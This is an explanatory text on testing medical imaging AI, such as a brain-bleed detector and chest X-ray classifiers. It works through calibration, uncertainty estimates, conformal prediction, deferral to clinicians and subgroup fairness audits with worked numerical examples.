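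The objection to local testing is that small hospitals have too few patients. If a hospital performs 1,500 head CTs a year and 2% show a bleed, it sees 30 bleeds a year. If the software catches 27 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%, so the product could be excellent or poor. Collecting 200 bleeds would take nearly seven years, and by then the hospital would probably have a new scanner and a new version of the software would be out. *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography* (Ramwala, 2025) adds that hospitals have little guidance on how to set up such tests.

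The objection is sound for sensitivity but much weaker for specificity, because even a small hospital has plenty of scans without bleeding. If the true specificity were 74%, a random sample of 100 such scans would typically give a confidence interval from about 65% to 82%, which is enough to rule out the 95% claimed in a brochure. Two radiologists could label those scans in a few days. A small hospital can therefore find out before deployment that a model will produce far too many false alerts, which was the main failure in Denmark, even though it can't detect a moderate loss of sensitivity.

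To estimate sensitivity, small hospitals need to combine their cases, preferably with hospitals that have similar scanners and patients. Seven hospitals with 30 bleeds a year each would have 210 in total. Ramwala's team built ClinValAI, an open-source system that lets institutions run several products on their own images in the cloud while protecting patient data and the makers' software, and used it to test FDA-cleared mammography products on examinations from seven regional US registries. The combined sensitivity could still hide poor results at one hospital, so each hospital should also have a radiologist review the bleeds missed there. Five thin subdural bleeds missed on the same scanner would be worth investigating even if the combined sensitivity were high.

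## Testing whether the model's confidence can be trusted

Suppose the maker of the bleed detector releases an update that squares every score, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The scans stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But the two versions give the same patient different probabilities of bleeding, and at most one can be right. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC and still give every patient a wrong probability.

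If radiologists simply open the highest-scoring head CT first, only the order matters. Many uses need more than that. The earlier rule of flagging every scan above 0.05 makes sense only if a score of 0.05 means a 5% risk. A hospital might also merge its head CTs into one queue with chest CTs that another product scores for clots in the lungs. If the bleed scores are twice as high as they should be, patients with clots will wait behind people who have nothing wrong with them. And a doctor who sees "60%" on the screen may wake a neurosurgeon. (How doctors respond to displayed confidence is a question for trials.)

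### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, testers sort the scans into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with the share of scans that show bleeding. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean the model overestimates the risk.

Suppose a second hospital runs the detector on 10,000 scans, of which 305 show bleeding.

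| Predicted probability | Scans | Bleeds expected | Bleeds found | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 80 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 75 | 5% |
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 150 | 30% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of scans in each bin:

ECE = Σ (scans in bin / all scans) × |observed share − predicted probability|

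Here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.0225. The result is only about two percentage points because 80% of the weight falls on scans that nobody will act on. For the 500 scans that doctors are most likely to act on, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points, and half of the expected bleeds aren't there. The diagram shows this at once, provided it also gives the number of scans in each bin.

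Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins and is unreliable on small test sets. For example, a bin from 0 to 20% might contain 100 scans predicted at 5% and 100 predicted at 15%, when the predicted finding is present in 10% of each group. The average prediction is also 10%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every prediction in it is off by 5 percentage points.

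The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The detector's Brier score at the second hospital is 0.0304, where lower is better. A program that gave every patient a probability of 3.05% would do slightly better, scoring 0.0296, even though the detector's AUC is 0.81. Correcting the probabilities in the three bins would lower the detector's score to 0.0255 without changing the order of the scans. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell patients apart, so you can't tell from a poor score which of the two is at fault.

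A hospital can find an error as large as the one in the top bin with far fewer than 10,000 scans. If the model gives 50 scans a 60% chance of bleeding and only 15 show it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 19% to 44%. That is far enough below 60% to show that the model overestimates the risk in these scans.

### Temperature scaling

Most miscalibrated networks are overconfident. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) cites a review of 218 deep-learning studies in medical imaging that found overconfidence across all kinds of scans and tasks. The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts every score with a single number, T, after training has finished:

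1. Developers set aside labelled scans that they use for neither training nor testing.
2. They convert each predicted probability p into a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. They divide every logit by T and convert it back into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).
4. They try different values of T and keep the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the set-aside scans.
5. They freeze T and measure calibration on the test set.

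A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125. A T below 1 makes the model more confident, so with T = 0.8 a score of 0.98 becomes 0.992. Scaling by T doesn't change how the scans rank by score, so the AUC stays the same.

Temperature scaling can work very well on data from the same source. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) mentions the same team's earlier study of cervical cell images, in which temperature scaling cut the ECE by 85% to 95% for every network they tried.

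Temperature scaling couldn't repair the detector at the second hospital, though. Dividing a logit by a positive number can move a probability towards or away from 50%, but never past it, so no temperature can turn 60% into 30%. The hospital would need Platt scaling, a correction with two numbers. Multiplying each logit by 0.75 and then subtracting 1.15 turns predictions of 1%, 10% and 60% into 1%, 5.7% and 30%, which is close to what the hospital observed.

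### Confidence on another hospital's X-rays

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature chosen at one hospital works at another. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs, using 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They used 202 other CheXpert images to fit a temperature for each network and condition, then applied those temperatures unchanged to about 1,800 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system.

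| Network and condition | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, MIMIC-CXR | ECE on MIMIC-CXR, before and after scaling | Average confidence in wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022, 0.028 | 83.3%, 86.4% |
| ResNet, fluid | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181, 0.181 | 72.1%, 76.4% |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049, 0.046 | 79.1%, 81.9% |
| DenseNet, fluid | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100, 0.105 | 70.2%, 74.1% |

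The AUC fell by 7 to 13 points, and the network that was better at detecting pneumothorax on CheXpert was the worse of the two on MIMIC-CXR. The size of the falls is uncertain because the team tested on the same 202 CheXpert images it had used to choose which checkpoint to keep, which inflates the CheXpert AUCs, and because the two confidence intervals for ResNet on pneumothorax overlap.

Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE, while confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. This rise was expected because all four temperatures were between 0.746 and 0.820, and a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The same thing would have happened at the home hospital, though Zhang and colleagues treat the rise as a safety problem that the ECE does not show. The ECE of 0.181 for fluid, which temperature scaling did not change, is more telling.

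Confidence in wrong answers is also hard to interpret when a disease is rare. If the network gives a patient with a pneumothorax a 17% probability of having one, this counts as a wrong answer held with 83% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model would produce many such cases, because some patients with a 17% risk do have the disease. The measure is still worth reporting alongside the ECE, preferably with missed disease and false alerts shown separately.

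Calibration can look better at a new hospital by chance. ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) for pneumothorax was 0.080 on CheXpert and 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pneumothorax was more common in MIMIC-CXR, which offset the network's underconfidence. The ECE also tends to be too high on a set as small as 202 images.

Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of calibration under shift, training 420 models on eight tasks. The data included mammograms from different scanners, retinal photographs and the same two chest X-ray collections. Models adapted from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective method was adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to fit the correction. This lowered the models' confidence on shifted data, but methods that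 improved calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the training data. A hospital with enough labelled scans of its own would do better to refit the correction on those.

### Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

Even perfect calibration only describes how often a model is right across a group of patients. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that knowing 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are correct doesn't identify the 30% that will fail. Many developers therefore calculate a separate uncertainty score for each scan.

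The usual method is a deep ensemble. Developers train the same design several times from different random starting points, run every copy on the scan, and average the probabilities. The spread between the copies can suggest why the average is uncertain. Suppose five copies all give one scan 0.5, and give a second scan 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 both times. The first scan itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because a faint bright line could be either blood or calcium. The copies disagree on the second because they learned different rules from the same training data, which probably contained too few scans of that kind.

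Mutual information measures this difference. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual copies' predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 0.5. The mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first scan and about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits for the second.

Training five networks takes a lot of computation, so some developers use Monte Carlo dropout instead. They run one network many times on the same scan, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and measure how much the output varies. *Confidence is Not Reliability*, a 2026 paper on outlining brain tumours, describes a network that was overconfident in its outlines of one part of the tumour. It also cites earlier work in which the variation measured with dropout was a poor guide to which pixels were wrong, but its total for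 each patient reliably indicated when the outline had failed.

Ensembles improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found them among the most effective methods, both on data like the training data and on data that differs from it, especially when developers calibrated each model before averaging. It is less clear that elaborate uncertainty measures identify errors better than the model's ordinary confidence score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around mutual information, but two simpler measures, the variance between models and the ensemble's top probability, ranked the errors better. A maker who advertises an uncertainty estimate should therefore be able to show that it identifies errors better than the ordinary score.

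### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, set out the standard version. With 99 labelled calibration scans and an allowed error of 10%, it works like this for the bleed detector:

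1. For each calibration scan, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true label from 1. A bleed that scored 0.8 gets 0.2, and a healthy scan that scored 0.1 gets 0.1.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new scan, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no more than 0.7. In other words, include any label with a probability of at least 30%.

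A new scan that scores 0.8 gets the set "bleed", one that scores 0.1 gets "no bleed", and one that scores 0.5 gets both. (If the 90th smallest result had been 0.2, a label would need a probability of at least 80% to be included, and the scan that scored 0.5 would get an empty set.) In the triage scheme that Li and colleagues examined, a doctor would review every patient except those whose set contains only "no bleed".

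The guarantee comes from counting the places where the new scan's result can rank among the other 99. If the new scan is drawn from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. In 90 of them, it is no larger than the 90th smallest, so the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which just produces more sets with both labels.

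But the guarantee is an average over all patients. At a prevalence of 2%, a program that always returned "no bleed" would satisfy a 90% guarantee. In general, with an allowed error α and a prevalence π, the guaranteed coverage of diseased patients is 1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative. To guarantee 90% coverage of the bleeds, the hospital would have to cut the allowed error to 0.2%. That requires at least 499 calibration scans, and the model would probably return both labels for a large share of patients.

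Li and colleagues found this failure in data on 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. One model predicted death from clinical information. After a correction for the local death rate, the scheme released more than half of the patients without review. Overall coverage was 91%, as intended, but the released patients included 39% of those who died. With a second model, based on measurements from CT images, the scheme released 41% of those who died, with or without the correction.

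One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for patients who have the disease. In the lung-cancer data this cut the 39% to 1.7%, but only by sending 96% of all patients to review. With an allowed error of 10%, a separate threshold needs at least nine patients with the event, and the calibration sets contained about seven on average. The bleed detector would need about 450 consecutive scans to collect nine bleeds. The lung-cancer cohort was small and the repeated tests all reused the same 123 patients, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the nine-patient minimum applies to any dataset with the same allowed error.

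*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports similar failures in images. With seven kinds of skin lesion, overall coverage was as guaranteed, but the sets contained the true label too often for harmless moles and too seldom for melanoma. With microscope slides, coverage held at the clinics that had supplied the calibration images, but fell short at two others and when the researchers changed the proportion of slides with tumour. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, so a hospital can regain the guarantee by using labelled images of its own.

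They also doubt that the method is much use for yes-or-no questions. A 90% guarantee allows 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong single answers and 10% sets with both labels. It also allows 10% wrong single answers and 90% sets with both labels, in which case every definite answer is wrong.

The same averaging can hide poor coverage in some groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that sets wider than necessary for most people hid a shortfall in coverage among those at high risk of Alzheimer's disease.

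### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the development data, so that nobody relies on the model's output for them. A typical detector measures how far the model's internal features for a scan are from those for the development scans, or treats a low probability for the model's top prediction as a warning. Developers then choose a cut-off, often one that lets 95% of ordinary scans through.

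Suppose 50 of the 10,000 head CTs are unfamiliar to the model because they show children or patients with metal plates, or are neck scans sent to the wrong software. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 40 useful warnings and about 498 needless ones. That may be acceptable if a warning only means that the scan is read in the usual way.

The harder problem is that detecting unfamiliar scans is not the same as detecting wrong answers. A scan showing a thin subdural bleed in an elderly patient, taken on the hospital's usual scanner, is familiar, so a detector that works as intended will not flag it even if the model misses the bleed. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that these detectors may mistake difficult but ordinary cases for unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection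 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also criticizes these methods.

Nor do unfamiliar images necessarily look odd. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration was mostly worse on X-rays for which the automatic labels listed none of a dozen other conditions, although these look like the simpler images. Most of the diseased patients in the training data had several conditions at once, so a patient with only one was the unusual case. (There were just 149 such X-rays, so the difference may be partly chance.)

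### Deferring to a clinician

A hospital can use any uncertainty score by letting the model handle the scans it is most certain about and sending the rest to a doctor. To evaluate this scheme, testers plot the error rate against coverage, which here means the share of scans left to the model. They sort the scans by certainty, remove the least certain ones step by step, and calculate the error rate among those that remain.

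At its original threshold, the bleed detector makes 510 errors on 10,000 scans, of which 490 are false alerts and 20 are missed bleeds. Suppose the false alerts have middling scores and the missed bleeds all score 0.01, as in the earlier example of confident misses.

| Coverage | False alerts left | Missed bleeds left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 | 20 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 190 | 20 | 2.3% |
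| 80% | 40 | 20 | 0.75% |

Deferral hasn't caught any of the 20 missed bleeds, even though the curve looks excellent. If the hospital stopped reading the scans with high-confidence predictions, nobody would look at those 20. Testers should therefore draw a separate curve for missed disease.

Real curves often have the same attractive shape. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, accuracy came close to 100% on the most certain cases, but coverage dropped substantially. Uncertainty was also higher for high-risk cysts, so deferring uncertain cases would tend to send high-risk patients to a doctor.

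RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the most encouraging evidence, which comes from Dutch breast screening. Verboom and colleagues took 41,469 past examinations, chose their thresholds on half of them and tested on the other half. The model alone classified the 38% of examinations for which its prediction was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and the share of women recalled for more tests was also almost the same.

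The certainty figure was a useful guide to the model's accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, although cancer was about equally common in both groups. The model would have confidently missed only one cancer that screening had originally found. It was an early cancer, visible as calcifications, in a 52-year-old woman, and the first of her two radiologists had missed it too. But the study tested the scheme on past examinations from a single region, so it can't show how the scheme would do on new equipment or with radiologists who know that the model has already removed the easier cases.

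### Confident errors

Deferring cases to a radiologist looks much less effective when the scans come from another source. On its own data, the thyroid ensemble of Sadib and colleagues had an ECE of 0.0138, sent 31% of images to a radiologist, and advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 cancers. On an outside collection, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, its ECE rose to 0.19, and it sent 83.7% of images for review. Sending more images for review is a fairly safe way to fail, but it leaves radiologists with most of the work. The results on the ensemble's own data may also be too optimistic, because that data had no patient identifiers and images of one patient could have been in both the training and test sets.

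On ordinary chest X-rays, uncertainty estimates catch some of a model's errors but miss most. *SpatialUQ* (2026) used a network trained on the NIH collection to test a method that needs no access to a model's internals. Referring the most uncertain 4.3% of images (1,091) caught 640 of the network's 6,399 failures, or 10%. A random selection of that size would have caught about 270. The paper advises against relying on the method for small lesions such as lung nodules. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that models were especially overconfident about conditions that were rare in their training data.

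The test closest to the running example used an FDA-cleared bleed detector. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding and ran them alongside the product on 2,919 head CTs at Stanford, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. A radiologist could have more confidence in the product's answer when all five networks agreed with it, and should look more closely when few or none did.

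The product missed 532 bleeds, judging by the paper's counts. For 117 of them, or 22%, all five networks agreed that there was no bleeding. Most of the cases that all five got wrong involved either very faint bleeds or harmless features that closely resemble blood. Networks trained on similar scans tend to get the same scans wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent assessments. Fang and colleagues warn that a unanimous wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

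At those rates, about 5,200 of the example hospital's 10,000 scans would fall in the most reassuring category, "no bleed, all models agree". About 18 of the 200 patients with bleeding would be in that category. Each patient's risk there is low, roughly 1 in 290, but a radiologist who skimmed those scans would be skimming 9% of the bleeds.

The scheme was much better at catching false alerts than missed findings. At a prevalence of 5%, having radiologists recheck the doubtful alerts improved accuracy among the product's positive results by 38%, with needless rechecks in 0.14% of cases. For its negative results, the improvement was 0.41%, with 1.4% needless rechecks. These figures hold only if the radiologist is always right on the second look.

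Few hospitals can run such tests on the products they already own. Navarro-Ballester (2026) writes in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* that uncertainty estimates are not yet common in cleared or deployed systems, which tend to offer a simple confidence score at most. The Geneva product gave only a yes or a no, which is not enough to draw a reliability diagram. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask the maker for the underlying scores on a set of local scans. The alternative is to build an outside monitor like the one at Stanford, but its five networks were trained on 18,370 labelled scans, and the gains from adding more levelled off only after about 10,000.

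## Testing performance across groups of patients

To check whether a model performs differently across groups of patients, testers run a subgroup audit, which reports results separately for sets of patients defined by a trait such as sex, age, race or scanner type. The bleed detector in the example finds 180 of 200 bleeds. Suppose it finds 102 of 110 in men (93%) and 78 of 90 in women (87%). If the gap is real, women with a bleed are left in the normal queue nearly twice as often as men with one. The gap could also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of women to 15 points in favour of men.

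### Planning the audit

The team should list the subgroups before anyone sees the results. Suppose ten subgroups contain 20 bleeds each, and the model's true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. About three times in four, at least one subgroup will have a measured sensitivity of 80% or lower by chance. Someone who looks for a bad result will usually find one, and a maker who wants a favorable report can leave that subgroup out.

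The list should include intersections, such as women over 80, because good averages can hide them. In an extreme case, with 50 bleeds in each of four groups, the model finds 49 in younger men, 41 in older men, 41 in younger women and 49 in older women. Sensitivity is 90% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, yet it is only 82% in two of the four groups. (Hidden stratification needs the separate checks described earlier, because nobody has recorded the trait that matters.)

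For each subgroup, the team compares sensitivity, the share of healthy patients flagged, and calibration, all at the threshold the hospital will use. Comparing AUCs alone can hide differences between groups at that threshold. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the winning model from a 2020 skin-cancer competition on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. Its AUC was similar for patients under 65 (0.853) and older patients (0.833). But at a threshold that caught about 95% of melanomas, it flagged 46% of the harmless lesions in the younger group and 76% in the older one.

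Earlier fairness benchmarks for medical images had mostly compared AUCs. Dominique and colleagues added a calibration test that needs no list of subgroups. They trained a second set of models to predict, from traits such as age and sex, where the classifier's probabilities would be too high or too low, and checked those predictions on images held back from training. On the competition's own 10,982 images, AUC did not differ significantly between men and women of similar age, but the winning model failed the calibration test, mainly by overestimating risk. Age was the patient trait most closely tied to the errors.

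The test used a tolerance of zero, so almost any model would fail it on a large enough data set. It also doesn't show how far off the probabilities were, which a reliability diagram for each age group would show. The data also provide little evidence about performance by skin colour, because only 22 of the 603 images showed skin of type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and none showed the two darkest types. The paper's discussion describes the winning model as significantly worse for type I than for type II, but the paper's results show no significant difference.

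### How many patients each group needs

Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the disease, so even in an audit of thousands of scans, it may be calculated from a few dozen people. With so few cases, the confidence interval is wide, as in the earlier example of 45 bleeds found out of 50.

Comparing two groups takes more patients than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities s₁ and s₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many diseased patients:

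n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 90% in one group of patients and 80% in another, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, requires 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196, scans with bleeds from each group. If 2% of scans show a bleed, that means collecting about 10,000 scans per group.

| Diseased patients per group | Interval around 90% | Smallest gap the audit would probably detect | Scans per group at 2% prevalence |
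|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 36 points | 1,000 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 22 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 15 points | 5,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 10 points | 10,000 |
| 500 | 87% to 92% | 6 points | 25,000 |

The example hospital has about 100 bleeds in each sex, so it would probably miss a ten-point gap in sensitivity. For an ethnic group that makes up 5% of patients, collecting 200 bleeds would take 200,000 consecutive scans. Most hospitals can't wait for that many, so they have to pool cases or search their archives, despite the bias towards obvious bleeds described earlier. False-alert rates are easier to compare, because about 2,200 healthy patients per group are enough to tell a rate of 5% from one of 7%.

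Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined what happens when an audit is too weak. They simulated patients with 16 diseases and audited models that predicted risk from health records, not images, so their results describe the auditing method rather than gaps in real clinics. They point out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and the printed output looks the same in each case.

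Age was the clearest example of a trait with too few patients in one of its groups. The gap between age groups, measured as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and in false alerts, averaged 11 points but was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 traits, the observed gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect. Significance was also a poor guide to the size of a gap. A 27-point gap by race was significant for 11 diseases because the smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease, while a 19-point gap by access to food was significant for all 16.

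Roy and colleagues also tested a tool for finding the cause of a performance gap. It identified the correct cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns of data, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and it gave no warning.

An audit report should therefore give the smallest detectable gap beside each result and say when a result is inconclusive. To claim that performance is equal, a model's maker should set a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The comparison of men and women in the opening example would fail that test, even though the difference is not statistically significant.

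### Three definitions of fairness, and why two of them conflict

Under the equal error rates criterion (also known as equalised odds), a model is fair if its sensitivity and false-alert rate are the same in every group. A model is calibrated within groups if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the patients given a probability of 30% have the condition. Under minimax fairness, also called worst-group performance, the best model is the one with the highest performance in its worst-served group, even if its performance differs between groups.

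A model generally can't satisfy the first two definitions if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a bleed detector gives each patient a score of either 50% or 1%, and flags everyone who scores 50%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 50% | 100, of whom 50 are bleeding | 20, of whom 10 are bleeding |
| Scored 1% | 1,000, of whom 10 are bleeding | 1,000, of whom 10 are bleeding |
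| Prevalence | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity | 50/60 = 83% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50/1,040 = 4.8% | 10/1,000 = 1.0% |

Both scores match the actual rate of bleeding in each group, so the model is perfectly calibrated for both. Yet it misses half of the bleeds in younger patients and a sixth of those in older patients. A smaller share of younger patients get high scores because fewer of them are bleeding, and the ten bleeds the model misses are a larger share of their total.

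The general proof is short. Let π be the prevalence in a group, a the average score of its diseased patients and b the average score of its healthy ones. If the model is calibrated, the average score in the group equals the prevalence:

π = πa + (1 − π)b, which rearranges to b / (1 − a) = π / (1 − π)

If a and b are the same in two groups, the left side is the same for both. The right side differs when the prevalence differs. The only way out is a perfect model, with a = 1 and b = 0. (The proof concerns average scores. At one particular threshold, the error rates of a calibrated model can still happen to match.)

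Equalising the error rates can leave alerts less reliable for one group than for another. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, an alert is right 51% of the time for the older patients and 27% of the time for the younger ones. A radiologist who learns from experience that about half of all alerts are right would trust alerts for younger patients too much.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

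Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known subgroup audit in medical imaging, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on three large US collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 X-rays in total. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. They counted ill patients as underdiagnosed if the network gave them this label, and used the same threshold for everyone.

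In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid, which mostly covers people on low incomes. It was often even more common among patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. In the NIH collection, by contrast, underdiagnosis was most common among men and patients over 80, although the test set held only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

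The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alerts, in which the network labels a healthy person as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a network that was simply worse for these groups would make more errors of both kinds. But the younger patients in the table above also have more missed disease and fewer false alerts, even though that model is perfectly calibrated.

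Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that a single threshold is expected to produce unequal error rates when the prevalence of "no finding" differs widely between groups. In the Stanford collection, CheXpert, that label applied to 7–9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14–21% of younger women. A later experiment by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, fits this explanation for race. On MIMIC-CXR, their standard network underdiagnosed Black patients more than white patients at a fixed threshold, but its AUC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Prevalence can't fully explain the differences by age, because the AUC itself was much lower in older patients.

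Their second objection is that if doctors underdiagnose a group, the errors enter the labels in both the training set and the test set, and the audit can then favour the wrong model. Suppose 100 women have a bleed and the original radiologists reported only 80. A biased model has learned to miss the other 20 and flags 72 of the 80. A fair model also flags 72 of the 80, plus 18 of the 20 that nobody reported. Both have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true sensitivity is 72% for the biased model and 90% for the fair one. The fair model looks worse in the audit because its 18 extra detections are counted as false alerts.

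Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the related problem of confounding. For instance, if the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average than the white patients, a difference in performance caused by age will look like one caused by race unless testers compare patients of similar age.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in the original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because the group with more missed disease is at a disadvantage regardless of why. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause, but point out that the remedy depends on it. A hospital can adjust a threshold to account for prevalence, while correcting biased labels probably requires experts to relabel the images.

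To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues also had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that a language program had marked "no finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so the program's errors probably don't explain the gaps between those groups. It was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the networks also did worst. However, the radiologist read the reports but not the X-rays, so the check couldn't show whether the original doctors had missed disease more often in some groups.

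The 2021 audit showed that using one threshold gave unequal error rates across patient groups, but it did not establish that the networks had learned a bias against particular patients. The unequal error rates are still reason enough not to install software at a threshold that produces them.

### Finding the cause of a gap

When an audit finds a gap, the team needs to know why before it changes anything. For the bleed detector, the main possibilities are these:

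| Possible cause | Check | Remedy if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Experts who don't know the patient's group reread scans, including some reported as normal | Label the data again |
| Prevalence | Compare AUC and calibration, which may be similar in both groups | Review the threshold |
| Image quality | Compare groups on the same scanner, and count blurred scans | Change how the hospital takes the scans |
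| Stage or type of disease | Compare patients whose bleeds are of similar size | Train on more bleeds of the difficult type |
| Too little training data | Retrain with more patients from the group | Collect more cases |

Suppose the team measures every bleed in the opening example. The model found 30 of 40 small bleeds in women and 18 of 24 in men, which is 75% in both. It found 48 of 50 large bleeds in women (96%) and 84 of 86 in men (98%). Comparing bleeds of similar size removes almost all of the gap between women and men, because small bleeds made up 44% of the women's bleeds and 22% of the men's. The model is still more likely to miss a bleed in a woman, but the way to help women is to make it better at finding small bleeds, which would help men too.

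Reviews can suggest which sources of bias to check first. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) sorted the instances of bias described in published studies by source. Unrepresentative data made up 38% of the instances and labelling 19%. These percentages show how often researchers reported each source, but they don't measure how much it contributed to any performance gap.

Audits also leave out people who never had a scan. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients in US emergency departments were less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other differences. A model could perform equally well across groups of scanned patients and still benefit Black patients less overall.

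### Recognising race, and the newer foundation models

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in research published in 2022 that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical images alone. The review *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* summarises the preprint. The networks could do this on several types of image, including chest CT, and on data from outside sources. Age and tissue density did not account for the result. The information was spread across the whole image, and the networks could still recognise race after the team degraded the images so badly that experts could no longer tell they were medical images. A doctor therefore can't tell from a scan whether a model has used race, and cropping out one region won't remove the information.

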